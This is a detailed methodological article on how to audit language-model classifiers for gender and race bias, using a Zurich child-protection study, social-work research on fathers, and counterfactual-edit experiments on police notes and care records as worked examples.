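The number of records needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect and how often they are willing to miss it. A common standard is 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, it would be statistically significant in four out of five studies of that size.

Suppose the true miss rates are 8% and 16%, and each group has $n$ records in which the condition is present. The estimated difference has a standard error, its typical sampling error, of:

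$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.08\cdot0.92+0.16\cdot0.84}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.208}{n}}$$

To be significant, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that bar, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.08 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives:

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\cdot0.208}{0.08^2}\approx255$$

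That is 255 uncooperative mothers and 255 uncooperative fathers. If 18% of parents are uncooperative, a random sample would need about 1,400 reports to include that many of each. At the preprint's estimate of ten minutes per report, each expert would spend nearly 240 hours reading.

With 37 and 31 positives, the Zurich comparison had about a 17% chance of detecting a difference of this size. If the miss rate was 8% for mothers, it would have had to be about 35% for fathers to give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study was therefore likely to find no significant difference in misses whether or not the model treats the parents differently.

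Detecting a gap in accuracy takes fewer reports than detecting a gap in misses, because every label counts toward accuracy, whether or not the condition is present. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formula for paired data, which replaces the sum inside the square root with the variance of the within-pair difference. For the Zurich gap of eight points, the formula gives about 260 reports if no report has both labels wrong, and about 90 if all seven errors on mothers overlap with errors on fathers. A hundred reports was a reasonable number for comparing accuracy but far too few for comparing misses.

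Kotawala also warns that common power calculators make it easy to calculate the sample size for two separate groups and then wrongly multiply it by one minus the correlation between paired answers. With three of the five tools and formulas compared, this gives about half the required number of records. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 records instead of the correct 1,028.

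### Reading more of the flagged records

Experts comparing precision can save time by concentrating on flagged records. They would need about 78 flagged mothers and 78 flagged fathers to distinguish 89% from 72%, the figures in the Zurich sample. They would have to review about 440 randomly sampled reports to find that many, but at most 156 if they picked from the model's list of flags.

The same approach does not work for miss rates. It finds uncooperative parents faster, but the extra ones it finds are those the model has already flagged. The Zurich sample contained 37 uncooperative mothers, about twice as many as a random sample of 100 would, but when the records are weighted properly, it provides slightly less evidence about misses than the random sample. At a true miss rate of 8% and a base rate of 18%, a sample divided like Zurich's gives an estimate with about 20% more variance than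 a random sample of the same size, because it includes fewer of the unflagged records where misses occur.

A short check of the unflagged records cannot rule out misses either. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this problem in searches of legal and medical documents, where a small sample of the documents not retrieved may contain nothing relevant, making the search look perfect. Suppose experts read 100 unflagged Zurich reports and found no uncooperative mother. Wilson's interval would still allow for misses in up to 3.7% of such reports. Across 24,509 unflagged mothers, that could mean as many as about 900 missed mothers and a miss rate of 16%.

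A second, more inclusive screening method, such as a keyword search or another model told to flag anything doubtful, can reduce the number of records experts need to review. The Zurich retrieval method might work, since on the likelier reading it missed only 4 or 5 of 68 uncooperative parents. Suppose the screen selects 30% of records and these contain 95% of the positives. If the main model's miss rate is the same inside and outside the screened set, experts need to review about 740 records per group instead of 1,400. Roughly 550 would come from the screened set and 190 from the rest. Those 190 would probably contain only two or three positives, but they are needed to estimate how many cases both methods miss.

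The main model and the screen may well miss the same records. If the main model misses half of the positives that the screen misses, the requirement rises to about 1,030 records per group. The saving is clearest when each record belongs to only one group, as in a comparison of Black and white families. A random Zurich report already provides labels for two parents, so drawing separate samples for mothers and fathers could cancel out the saving.

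Other fields also use this stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes it for estimating how many rule-breaking comments a platform fails to catch. Because people label the sampled comments and the calculation reweights them, a poor or unfair screening model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten probability bands reduced the spread of the estimated recall (one minus the miss rate) from 0.034 to 0.014. But in one set of results in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), with budgets of 100 to 600 labels, ordinary stratification produced errors that matched those of random sampling or exceeded them by up to 10%. Stratification helps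 only if the bands separate records that are easy to estimate from those that are not.

### Repeated runs and related records

The Zurich model does not always give the same answer to the same report. Stoll and colleagues set its temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0.6, as the developers recommend. In the substance study described earlier, two runs with identical settings agreed on 92% to 97% of drug labels. If 5% of the cooperation labels changed between runs, with changes equally likely in either direction, the gap between mothers and fathers would typically shift by about three points even though the reports were the same.

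Researchers can measure this instability by running the model several times, and averaging the results reduces it. But ten runs on 100 reports do not provide 1,000 independent observations, because the reports and expert labels stay the same. Arawjo advises showing how much the model's answers vary for each item, because an average across runs can hide a few records on which the answer keeps changing.

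Records can also be related. A family may have several reports, and one social worker may write dozens in the same style. Few families would appear twice in a sample of 100 from 12,607 cases, but related records are more of a concern in larger samples. If 1,400 reports came in equal numbers from 14 agencies, and errors within an agency had a correlation of just 0.01, the sample would estimate accuracy for one parent about as precisely as 700 independent reports. The loss of precision would be smaller for the gap in accuracy between parents if an agency's style affected both equally.

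Kotawala found a similar effect in a public ranking of language models based on 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably. The number rose to six when the calculation allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

### Testing many subgroups

An agency may want to compare more groups than mothers and fathers. Combining race, age band and sex creates many subgroups, and the tool will seem to do worse on some of them by chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, checked COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending, across 58 subgroups defined by race, sex and age. Even if a tool treated all 58 subgroups identically, testing each one separately at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average.

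The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The Zurich preprint reports accuracy gaps for four systems, so testing all four would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The largest model's gap would then be significant under the exact McNemar test only if all seven of its errors on mothers overlapped with errors on fathers. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests use the same records and their results are positively correlated. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which estimates the correlations by resampling.

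Cherian and Candès certify that a model works adequately for every subgroup by calculating bounds that all hold together with, say, 95% confidence. To flag subgroups that may be suffering harm, they use a more lenient standard, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, because they consider a false alarm less serious than a false assurance. In the COMPAS data on 6,781 people, they looked for subgroups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above average and set that limit at 10%.

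No correction can make up for having too few people. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from kidney medicine in which 511 patients met the usual minimum for building a prediction model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients but only 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how large a group must be for a test to show that it receives unfavourable decisions more often. If 90% of all people receive an unfavourable decision, the group needs at least 35 members, even if every member receives one. A subgroup below this threshold, which they call a resolution limit, might be treated very badly without any test being able to detect it.

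### When no gap appears

A non-significant difference does not show that a model treats two groups equally, though people often read it that way. The smallest Zurich model labelled 79% of mothers and 81% of fathers correctly. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 90% interval for that gap runs from 11 points in fathers' favour to 7 points in mothers' favour. The data cannot rule out a gap as large as the largest model's, in the opposite direction.

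To support a claim of equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example five points, and claim equivalence only if they can reject a true gap of that size or larger in either direction. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap has to lie between −5 and +5 points, and none of the four Zurich systems comes close to meeting that condition.

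Showing that two groups have nearly equal miss rates usually takes more records than finding a large difference. If the miss rate is 12% in both groups, showing with 80% power that the rates differ by less than five points takes about 720 positives per group. At an 18% base rate, that means about 4,000 randomly sampled reports from each group. An agency that can't review that many can still publish the confidence interval for the difference, which shows how large a gap remains possible.

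In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a rule for deciding what to do with such uncertain results. It combines the size of the gap, the probability that the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the interval and the number of relevant cases in the subgroup. The result is a recommendation to fix the model, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. In their simulations, this rule reduced the average penalty assigned to wrong decisions by 19% compared with acting on the gap alone. The penalties depend on whether an agency considers an unnecessary fix or a missed bias worse. The difference in misses in Zurich seems to call for more data because it is large enough to matter if real but is based on eight errors.

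Acting too early can also waste effort. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* describes a dataset with so few people over 50 that the fairness results depended on how the researchers split it into training and test sets. A correction fitted to one split may target a gap that does not really exist.

### Borrowing information from other groups

When a subgroup is too small to assess on its own, researchers can use what they know about similar ones. If a model misses 4 of 10 positives in one small group and about 12% elsewhere, the true rate for that group is probably well below 40%. One method, empirical Bayes, pulls each group's observed rate $Z$ towards the overall average $\mu$:

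$$\text{estimate}=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(Z-\mu)$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the true rates vary between groups, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the observed rate varies by chance. Suppose the true rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points. With 4 misses in 10, the estimate is about 17%. With 80 misses in 200, the observed rate is still 40%, but the estimate is about 35%, because chance is a much less plausible explanation for a rate that high in 200 cases than in 10.

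Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, take this further for prediction models that produce a numerical score. They fit a second model of how the scores depend on the true outcome, the subgroup and other characteristics, and calculate error rates from it. Data on older men of one ethnicity, for example, then help estimate the error rates for younger men of the same ethnicity. These estimates depend on the second model being accurate, so they check it against a simple description of each subgroup's scores and recommend returning to the plain estimates if the second model does worse. The method doesn't directly suit the Zurich system, which produces a category and no score.

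*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only the error rates. It treats each subgroup's rate as a sum of contributions from race, age, sex and other factors, plus an adjustment for their combination. A penalty shrinks contributions that the data do not support, often to zero. The team tested the method on hospital records of people with diabetes, using samples of 5,000 from almost 74,000 admissions. A sample could contain just six Hispanic women over 80.

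For groups of 25 or fewer, the regression estimates were much closer to the truth than the separate ones. The regression confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still, but excluded the true value too often. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences in miss rates between the subgroups. They attributed this to wide intervals and small numbers, and explicitly did not treat it as evidence of equal performance.

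Unlabelled records can also help researchers estimate fairness measures. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes work by Gao and Gronsbell, who combine a small labelled set with a larger unlabelled one and fill in the missing outcomes with calibrated predictions. A related technique, prediction-powered inference, uses the expert-labelled records to correct the errors in a model's labels for the rest. According to Arawjo, this makes a set of human labels as useful as a set about 1.5 times its size when the squared correlation between model and human labels is 0.4. The squared correlation is roughly 0.4 for Zurich fathers after weighting and about 0.66 for mothers, which would make a set of human labels for mothers as useful as one nearly three times its size. Because the model's labels are less accurate for fathers, researchers also need more expert labels to estimate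 how many fathers are uncooperative.

Sharing information across subgroups would do little to help compare mothers and fathers. Two groups are too few to give a good estimate of how much groups usually differ, and pulling both rates towards their average would shrink the gap the researchers want to measure. These methods become useful when an agency divides parents further, for example by nationality, age and region. Even then, they can hide a real problem in a small group that differs from all the others, because its high error rate looks like chance until experts have labelled enough of its records.

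## Unequal records and disagreement between human reviewers

If the Zurich model really is less accurate for fathers, there are three possible causes. The model may handle text about fathers worse, the reports may contain less usable information about them, or the expert labels may be wrong more often for fathers, so that some of the model's correct answers count as errors. Stoll and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reports, because the two expert reviewers also had more difficulty with fathers. Before they discussed their disagreements, the kappa between them was 0.71 for mothers and 0.65 for fathers, almost the same as the model's 0.66 for fathers.

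### How much less the reviewers agreed about fathers

The two reviewers agreed on the label for 87 of 100 reports about mothers and 85 of 100 reports about fathers. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 12 points if the two samples are treated as independent. Detecting a true difference of two points with 80% power would take about 4,700 reports per group.

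Kappa makes the difference look larger, partly because fewer fathers than mothers fell into the smaller class, which raises the agreement expected by chance from 55% to 57%. If the reviewers had agreed on 87% of fathers too, their kappa for fathers would have been 0.70. The difference in base rates therefore explains only about 0.01 of the 0.06 gap, and the two extra disagreements explain the rest.

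The preprint compares the model's agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. This favors the model, because reaching a consensus resolves disagreements that remain in individual reviewers' labels. A fairer comparison would measure the model and the other reviewers against the same individual reviewer.

| Pair | Mothers | Fathers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 and reviewer 2 | 87% | 85% | +2 |
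| Model and reviewer 1 | 92% | 81% | +11 |
| Model and reviewer 2 | 87% | 80% | +7 |
| Reviewer 1 and consensus | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| Reviewer 2 and consensus | 90% | 93% | −3 |
| Model and consensus | 93% | 85% | +8 |

For mothers, the model agreed with each reviewer at least as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. For fathers, it agreed with each reviewer four or five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. If reports about fathers were equally hard for the model and the reviewers, both kinds of agreement should have fallen by about the same amount. Reviewer 1 was closer to the consensus for mothers, while reviewer 2 was closer for fathers. Neither comparison independently tests a reviewer's accuracy, because the two reviewers produced the consensus themselves.

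### Where the model's errors fell

The percentages in the table also show whether the model misclassified the reports on which the reviewers disagreed. Because there are only two possible labels, each disagreement leaves exactly one reviewer differing from the consensus. For mothers, reviewer 1 differed from the consensus on 3 reports and reviewer 2 on 10, which adds up to their 13 disagreements. For fathers, the figures are 8 and 7, which add up to their 15 disagreements. The discussions therefore never changed a label on which both reviewers had agreed.

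When the reviewers agreed, the model matched both of them or neither. When they disagreed, it matched exactly one. If $x$ is the number of parents on whom all three agreed, then:

$$\text{mothers: } 2x+13=92+87,\; x=83\qquad \text{fathers: } 2x+15=81+80,\; x=73$$

Subtracting these from the 87 and 85 labels on which the reviewers agreed gives the model's errors in each set:

| | Mothers | Fathers |
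|---|---|---|
| Model errors where the reviewers agreed | 4 of 87 (5%) | 12 of 85 (14%) |
| Model errors where the reviewers disagreed | 3 of 13 (23%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

All eight extra errors about fathers occurred in cases where two experts had separately reached the same answer. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between 5% and 14%. This result is only suggestive, because the test ignores the pairing of parents within reports and the comparison was not planned in advance. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the argument that fathers' reports were hard for both humans and the model to classify.

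The reports could still be part of the cause, because a record can contain little information without being ambiguous. Suppose a report contains a single sentence about the father. Both reviewers may conclude that it documents no lack of cooperation, while the model gives too much weight to one missed meeting or applies a criticism of "the parents" to him. On the more likely reading of the preprint's "True" class, the model wrongly flagged a lack of cooperation in 10 of its 15 errors about fathers. Either better records or a better model might prevent such errors.

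The reviewers' kappas also cast doubt on the preprint's statement that the reviewers, like the model, were more likely to miss non-cooperation in fathers. Kappa depends on how many parents each reviewer flags, so the published values can be used to work out roughly how many cases each one missed. On the more likely reading of "True", reviewer 2 missed 10 of the 37 uncooperative mothers and 6 of the 31 uncooperative fathers, while reviewer 1 missed at most one mother and two fathers. Their combined miss rates were about 14% for mothers and 13% for fathers. On the other reading, the rates would be about 2% for mothers and 5% for fathers. The preprint's statement would then be correct, which is some evidence for that reading.

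### What research on social work practice found

The idea that child protection records neglect fathers has support from outside the Zurich study. The most concrete figures come from Strega, Fleet and colleagues (2007), in *Connecting father absence and mother blame in child welfare policies and practice*. They read 116 child protection files from one agency in a mid-size Canadian city, all involving a mother who had at least one child as a teenager. Basic facts were missing far more often for the father of the first child than for the mother:

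| Detail not stated in the file | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 31.0% | 80.3% |
| Source of financial support | 24.5% | 57.9% |
| Race | 24.1% | 48.2% |
| Living situation | 2.6% | 39.3% |

Social workers had contacted 40% of the first fathers considered a risk to children, compared with 75% of those considered an asset. This contrast is partly circular, because the researchers used social workers' contact with a father as one criterion for classifying him as a risk, an asset or irrelevant. The agency also filed cases under the mother's name, which Strega and colleagues think encourages workers to concentrate on her. They cite British research, including work by Jonathan Scourfield, that found social workers avoiding fathers even where files carry the child's name. The Canadian files came from one agency and date from 1997 to 2005. A gap in a file may mean that a worker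 met the father but did not record it.

English case files show a similar problem. *Counting Fathers In*, a briefing from the Centre for Research on Children and Families on a project that ran from 2014 to 2017, describes 150 case files from three local authorities. Each file covered the year after a child protection plan began. Every child had at least one man involved in their life, but information about these men was patchy. The briefing has no equivalent figures for mothers.

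The same project followed 35 fathers and father figures for a year, with interviews at the start and end and roughly monthly phone calls in between. *The Trouble with Fathers* (Philip, Clifton and Brandon, 2019) draws on these interviews, and on focus groups with social workers, to examine how the fathers and social workers dealt with each other. A 21-year-old father said he held back in meetings because people took calm as not caring and anger as aggression. A social worker said it was easier to cut an angry man out of the process than an angry woman who was the children's only carer.

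Another father, Seb, had slapped his teenage daughter and tried to explain the family conflict behind it. The social worker's report described him as showing no remorse. He felt unheard and eventually withdrew from the process. A model reading his later records would probably label him uncooperative, and a human reviewer would probably agree. The label would be accurate, but a researcher counting such labels would not learn how the relationship broke down.

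Seb's case illustrates that a slanted record need not lower accuracy. If social workers describe a father's anger more harshly than a mother's, the reviewers and the model work from the same harsh description and can easily agree on the label. The slant would distort any comparison of how often mothers and fathers cooperate, but it would not create an accuracy gap. Sparse or contradictory text is a better explanation for a gap, but the interviews contain little evidence about it. Stoll and colleagues cite this research for the claim that social workers often assess fathers as simply cooperative or not, but Philip and colleagues describe a different judgement, between fathers seen as a risk and fathers seen as a resource.

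The interviews also leave out many of the fathers most relevant to a cooperation label. The English team recruited men through child protection conferences, so it heard less from those who never attended, and almost all the participants were white British. In *'Here's my story'*, Dominelli, Strega and colleagues (2010) analysed interviews with Canadian fathers whose children were in care. The men described trying to convince workers that they were good enough parents, and the researchers grouped their accounts into types such as the "misrepresented dad" and the "survivor dad". In *Working with Me, Working at Me*, the same team (Strega, Brown and colleagues, 2009) called the fathers interviewed for its project atypical because they were actively engaged with the system.

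Newer work suggests the imbalance persists and is hard to change. *Improving Safeguarding Through Audited Father-Engagement (ISAFE)* (Bierman, Akhurst and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of training for social workers in seven English authorities. The researchers assigned 31 teams to the training and 32 to usual practice. About two months afterwards, trained workers rated their confidence and competence with fathers about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale, but the number of fathers' contact details they reported having on file did not detectably change.

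Staff in the same authorities also audited case files before and after the training. They checked whether each file named the father, contained his contact details and recorded an invitation to case conferences, and whether he attended. According to the Fatherhood Institute's *Four ways UK social services could work better with fathers*, the gap between mothers and fathers narrowed on every indicator but remained above 20% on all except one. The institute was assessing a programme it had helped develop, and it gives no separate figures for each indicator.

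These studies make it likely that Zurich's reports also contain less about fathers, although the canton's standard outline may reduce the difference. None of the studies measured how much text concerns each parent or how reliably a reader can judge cooperation from it. The model's lower accuracy for fathers is not good evidence of an imbalance either, because a model that handled text about fathers badly would be less accurate for them even if the reports covered both parents equally.

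### How wrong labels create a gap

Mistakes in the expert labels can make an equally accurate model look unequal. If the model's true accuracy is $a$ and the experts mislabel a share $e$ of the records, independently of the model's own mistakes, its measured accuracy is:

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

The second term appears because the model and the experts agree when both are wrong. If a model is 93% accurate for both mothers and fathers, but 3% of the labels for mothers and 9% of those for fathers are wrong, the label errors alone lower its measured accuracy to about 90% for mothers and 85% for fathers.

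Reviewer disagreement gives a rough idea of how much this could matter in Zurich. If each reviewer makes independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of the records. Disagreement rates of 13% for mothers and 15% for fathers then imply error rates of about 7.0% and 8.2%. Using these as the label error rates in the formula above would give a gap of only one point. The consensus labels are presumably more accurate than either reviewer's alone, so the effect would be even smaller.

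Label errors could explain the whole eight-point gap only if both reviewers made the same mistake about many more fathers than mothers. This is possible, since the two have similar training and might both have learned to treat missing information about a father as a sign that nothing is wrong. Their agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake of this kind.

The model may have learned that assumption too, in which case label errors hide some of its mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong about 7 fathers in 100 and the labels are wrong about 9. If both are wrong about the same 5 fathers, they differ on only 6, 2 where only the model is wrong and 4 where only the labels are. The model then scores 94%, although its true accuracy is 93%. If the mistakes were unrelated, it would score about 85%. Label errors can therefore make an accuracy gap between groups look wider, hide it or reverse its direction.

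Miss rates are even more sensitive to experts' labeling errors. For example, a perfect model might classify 100 fathers, of whom 31 are uncooperative. If the experts correctly label all 31 but also mark 5 cooperative fathers as uncooperative, the model will appear to have missed 5 of 36, a miss rate of 14%, although it made no mistakes. On the likelier reading, the Zurich model's measured miss rate for fathers is 16%, also based on five cases.

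### Studies that could separate the explanations

The easiest way to test the Zurich labels would be to have new reviewers label some of the reports again. The important reports are those on the 4 mothers and 12 fathers about whom the original reviewers agreed with each other but not with the model. If new reviewers agreed with the model on most of the 12 fathers, the labels would be the main problem. The team would need to mix these reports with others where the model matched the original labels, because rechecking only the model's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it. At ten minutes per report, a third reviewer could reread the whole sample in about 17 hours.

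Additional reviewers also make the labels more accurate. If three people each mislabel 8% of reports and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct for assumptions that all three share, so recruiting people with different backgrounds would help, perhaps including parents who have been through child protection. To compare the model with a human fairly, researchers should also score one reviewer against labels which that reviewer did not help produce.

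Reviewers should not see the model's answer before giving their own, since a plausible explanation from a model can sway someone who is unsure. The Zurich reviewers worked independently of each other, but the preprint does not specify whether they could see the model's output. They did not just copy it, because both often contradicted its answers about fathers.

Keeping the individual labels would be more informative than publishing only the consensus. Researchers could then report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed records, as in the reconstruction above, or measure how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer. In Zurich, that agreement rate is nine points higher for mothers (89.5%) than for fathers (80.5%), so forcing a consensus evidently did not create the gap in accuracy.

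To test whether thin records explain the lower accuracy for fathers, researchers could mark which sentences concern the mother, the father or both, then compare accuracy for mothers and fathers with similar amounts of text. Suppose the model is 96% accurate for parents with plenty of text and 82% accurate for parents with little, regardless of sex. If 80% of mothers and 20% of fathers had plenty, overall accuracy would be about 93% for mothers and 85% for fathers, almost exactly the Zurich result. If the gap remained among parents with similar amounts of text, thin records could not be the whole explanation.

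An experiment could delete passages about mothers until both parents had the same amount of text. Experts would have to relabel the shortened reports, because the deleted passages might have contained the only evidence of a problem. The text about one parent might still be clearer than the text about the other, and the experiment would not show whether the model interprets the same sentence differently when it concerns a father.

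Researchers should also score "not enough information" as a separate answer. They could first compare how many mothers and fathers the experts consider impossible to assess, then calculate misses and false flags only for the rest. If the gap between mothers and fathers disappeared among parents who could be assessed, that would suggest the records caused it. Reviewers would need a stricter rule than in Zurich to separate this answer from "cooperation present". For example, they could be required to quote a passage that shows cooperation.

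Some of this information already exists, because the largest model assigned one of the three original categories to each parent in all 29,770 reports. The preprint, however, gives totals only for lack of cooperation. If the model assigned "no evidence" much more often to fathers, that would be the first direct sign from Zurich that the reports contain less about them. Counting these labels would require no new expert labels, but reviewers would have to check a sample by hand in case the model missed evidence about fathers.

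## Experiments that change only the person's sex or race

Researchers can test whether a model treats the same sentence differently for a father than for a mother by running a report through it twice, changing only the parent's stated sex in the second copy. They call this copy a counterfactual edit. The test needs no expert labels because it compares the model's two answers with each other.

It puts into practice a definition that the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, counterfactual fairness. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applies the definition to care records. Take a person with attribute $a$, such as being a woman, and other characteristics $x$. The model is fair to her if every possible output $y$ would be equally likely had her attribute been $a'$:

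$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid A=a,X=x)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid A=a,X=x)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the model's output, and the arrow means that someone sets the attribute to that value. Editing a text tests a narrower condition, because it holds the rest of the report fixed. If the parent had been a father instead of a mother, the social worker might have written a different report.

### Running the test

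A careful version of the experiment has seven steps:

1. Choose records, preferably real ones. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed its answers more often on criminal justice cases built from real defendants' charges and prior records than on synthetic cases.
2. Change every word that states the attribute, including names, titles and pronouns.
3. Check that nothing else changed. Researchers often have a language model do the rewriting, and it may also correct a typo or soften a phrase.
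4. Make a control copy that rewords the record without changing its meaning or the person's sex, and that alters about as many words as the swap did.
5. Classify every version several times with the same settings.
6. Count the changed labels, separately for each direction.
7. Fit a statistical model that treats all versions of one record as related.

A model can change many labels without treating either sex worse overall, so the direction of the changes matters. Suppose 15 labels in 100 change when "mother" is replaced with "father". If 8 change to "uncooperative" and 7 change from it, the labels are unstable but show almost no overall difference between mothers and fathers. If 13 change to "uncooperative" and 2 change from it, the model gives fathers that label more often (exact McNemar test, p = 0.007).

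The last step deals with the fact that some records attract a certain label whoever they describe. A note about a man sleeping in a doorway will suggest homelessness in every version. A mixed-effects model gives each record $j$ its own starting point $u_j$ and estimates the effects of race and sex on top of it:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Race}_{ij}+\beta_2\,\text{Sex}_{ij}+u_j$$

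Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that version $i$ of the record gets the label. Leaving out $u_j$ can hide a real effect. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of dental X-ray assessments, small sex effects in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became significant only after the analysis linked repeated assessments of the same image.

### Swapping a mother and a father

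Child protection reports are hard to edit in this way. Consider an invented one:

> The mother missed three of six appointments. She is seven months pregnant and spent one of those days in hospital. Leo, aged four, lives with her, and she has sole custody. The social worker invited the father to one meeting, and he came. The mother refuses joint meetings because he hit her last year.

| After exchanging the parents | Does the sentence still work? |
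|---|---|
| The father missed three of six appointments. | Yes |
| He is seven months pregnant and spent one of those days in hospital. | No |
| Leo lives with him, and he has sole custody. | It is possible, but suggests an unusual family history |
| The mother came to the one meeting to which the social worker invited her. | Yes |
| The father refuses joint meetings because she hit him last year. | It is possible, but a reader may judge the danger differently |

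When a record is changed to describe a man instead of a woman, the missed appointments can stay but the pregnancy cannot. The missed appointments count as direct evidence of a lack of cooperation under the Zurich prompts. Deleting the sentence about the pregnancy would also remove the excuse for one absence, which could change the correct label. It is better to write "spent one of those days in hospital" in both versions and leave out the pregnancy.

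Custody is harder to fix, because moving Leo to his father and leaving him with his mother both change more than the parent's sex. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) cites Czech justice ministry figures for 2024 in which 64.5% of cases ended with sole custody for the mother and 27.4% with custody for both parents, leaving about 8% for sole custody by the father and all other arrangements. A reader who learns that a father has sole custody may therefore suspect that something serious happened with the mother. But if the researcher leaves Leo with his mother and swaps only the other sentences, the parent who missed the appointments no longer lives with the child, and the absences may mean something else.

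When a report describes a mother and a father, swapping their sexes changes two people at once. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) avoids this by using four versions of each conflict story, one for every combination of the narrator's and the other person's gender. The same design would work for some child protection reports, since a version with two mothers changes only one parent. In German, the language of the Zurich reports, any swap also changes articles and many nouns, so the rewording control matters more.

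### Police notes from Boston

In the experiment closest to the Zurich task, models assigned labels rather than writing free text. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) had models look for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in Boston police officers' notes about encounters with the public. The notes had a median length of 81 words.

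For the bias test, the team picked 100 notes that each had one clearly identifiable subject. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 15 versions of each note, combining three descriptions of sex (female, male, unknown) with five of race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, white, unknown). The team classified all 1,500 texts with five combinations of model and prompt. One prompt quoted the definitions written for human coders, and the other had instructions refined by trial and error. The team used both prompts with two versions of Meta's Llama, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and only the first prompt with GPT-4o.

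The mixed-effects model produced 120 estimates of the effect of a stated sex or race across four conditions and five set-ups. Few remained significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The largest was 5.4 percentage points, for Asian subjects and alcohol dependence, in the small Llama model with the refined prompt. GPT-4o showed almost no effects except for alcohol dependence, where describing the subject as Black lowered the probability of a flag by 2.81 points and describing the subject as male raised it by 1.99 points.

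Relins and colleagues call these results broadly reassuring. Effects of two or three points are small compared with the variation they found when a model labelled the same note repeatedly. But effects of this size matter more for a rare condition. If a model flagged a quarter of the notes for alcohol dependence, a drop of 2.81 points would remove about one flag in nine.

Each effect is measured against a version in which the sex or race is unknown. For homelessness, the larger Llama model with the refined prompt flagged all four named racial groups less often than people of unknown race, by 2.07 to 3.44 points. The groups therefore differed from one another by at most 1.4 points, and the main effect came from mentioning race at all. The article gives no direct estimate of the difference between men and women, which a study of mothers and fathers would need. Its statistical model also adds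 the effects of race and sex together, so it could not detect a bias that affects only Black men, for example.

The researchers describe no systematic check that GPT-4o changed nothing else in each note. An accidental change in one version would usually add noise, but if GPT-4o consistently rewrote notes about one group more freely, the effect could look like bias in the classifier.

### Care records from London

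Rickman checked the edits more strictly. The study used social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs in one London borough. Llama 3 first produced a copy of each text with spelling and punctuation corrected, then a copy with the person's gender swapped. Software counted the words in each sentence of both copies, ignoring very common words and gendered words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded every pair in which the number of sentences or any sentence's word count differed, leaving 617 pairs.

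Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024, and the other two were from 2019.

Gemma's summaries of the male versions contained about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems, although the original texts used these words equally often for both sexes. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary described a hospital stay with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses did not explain the difference,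 because a search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary included a condition missing from the original.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in tone, themes or individual words. Llama 3 had also rewritten the source texts, which may have given it an advantage, but it rewrote both the male and the female versions, so this would not obviously hide a bias. Gemma's results differed from Llama 3's, so an agency can learn little about one model by testing another, even one of similar size and age.

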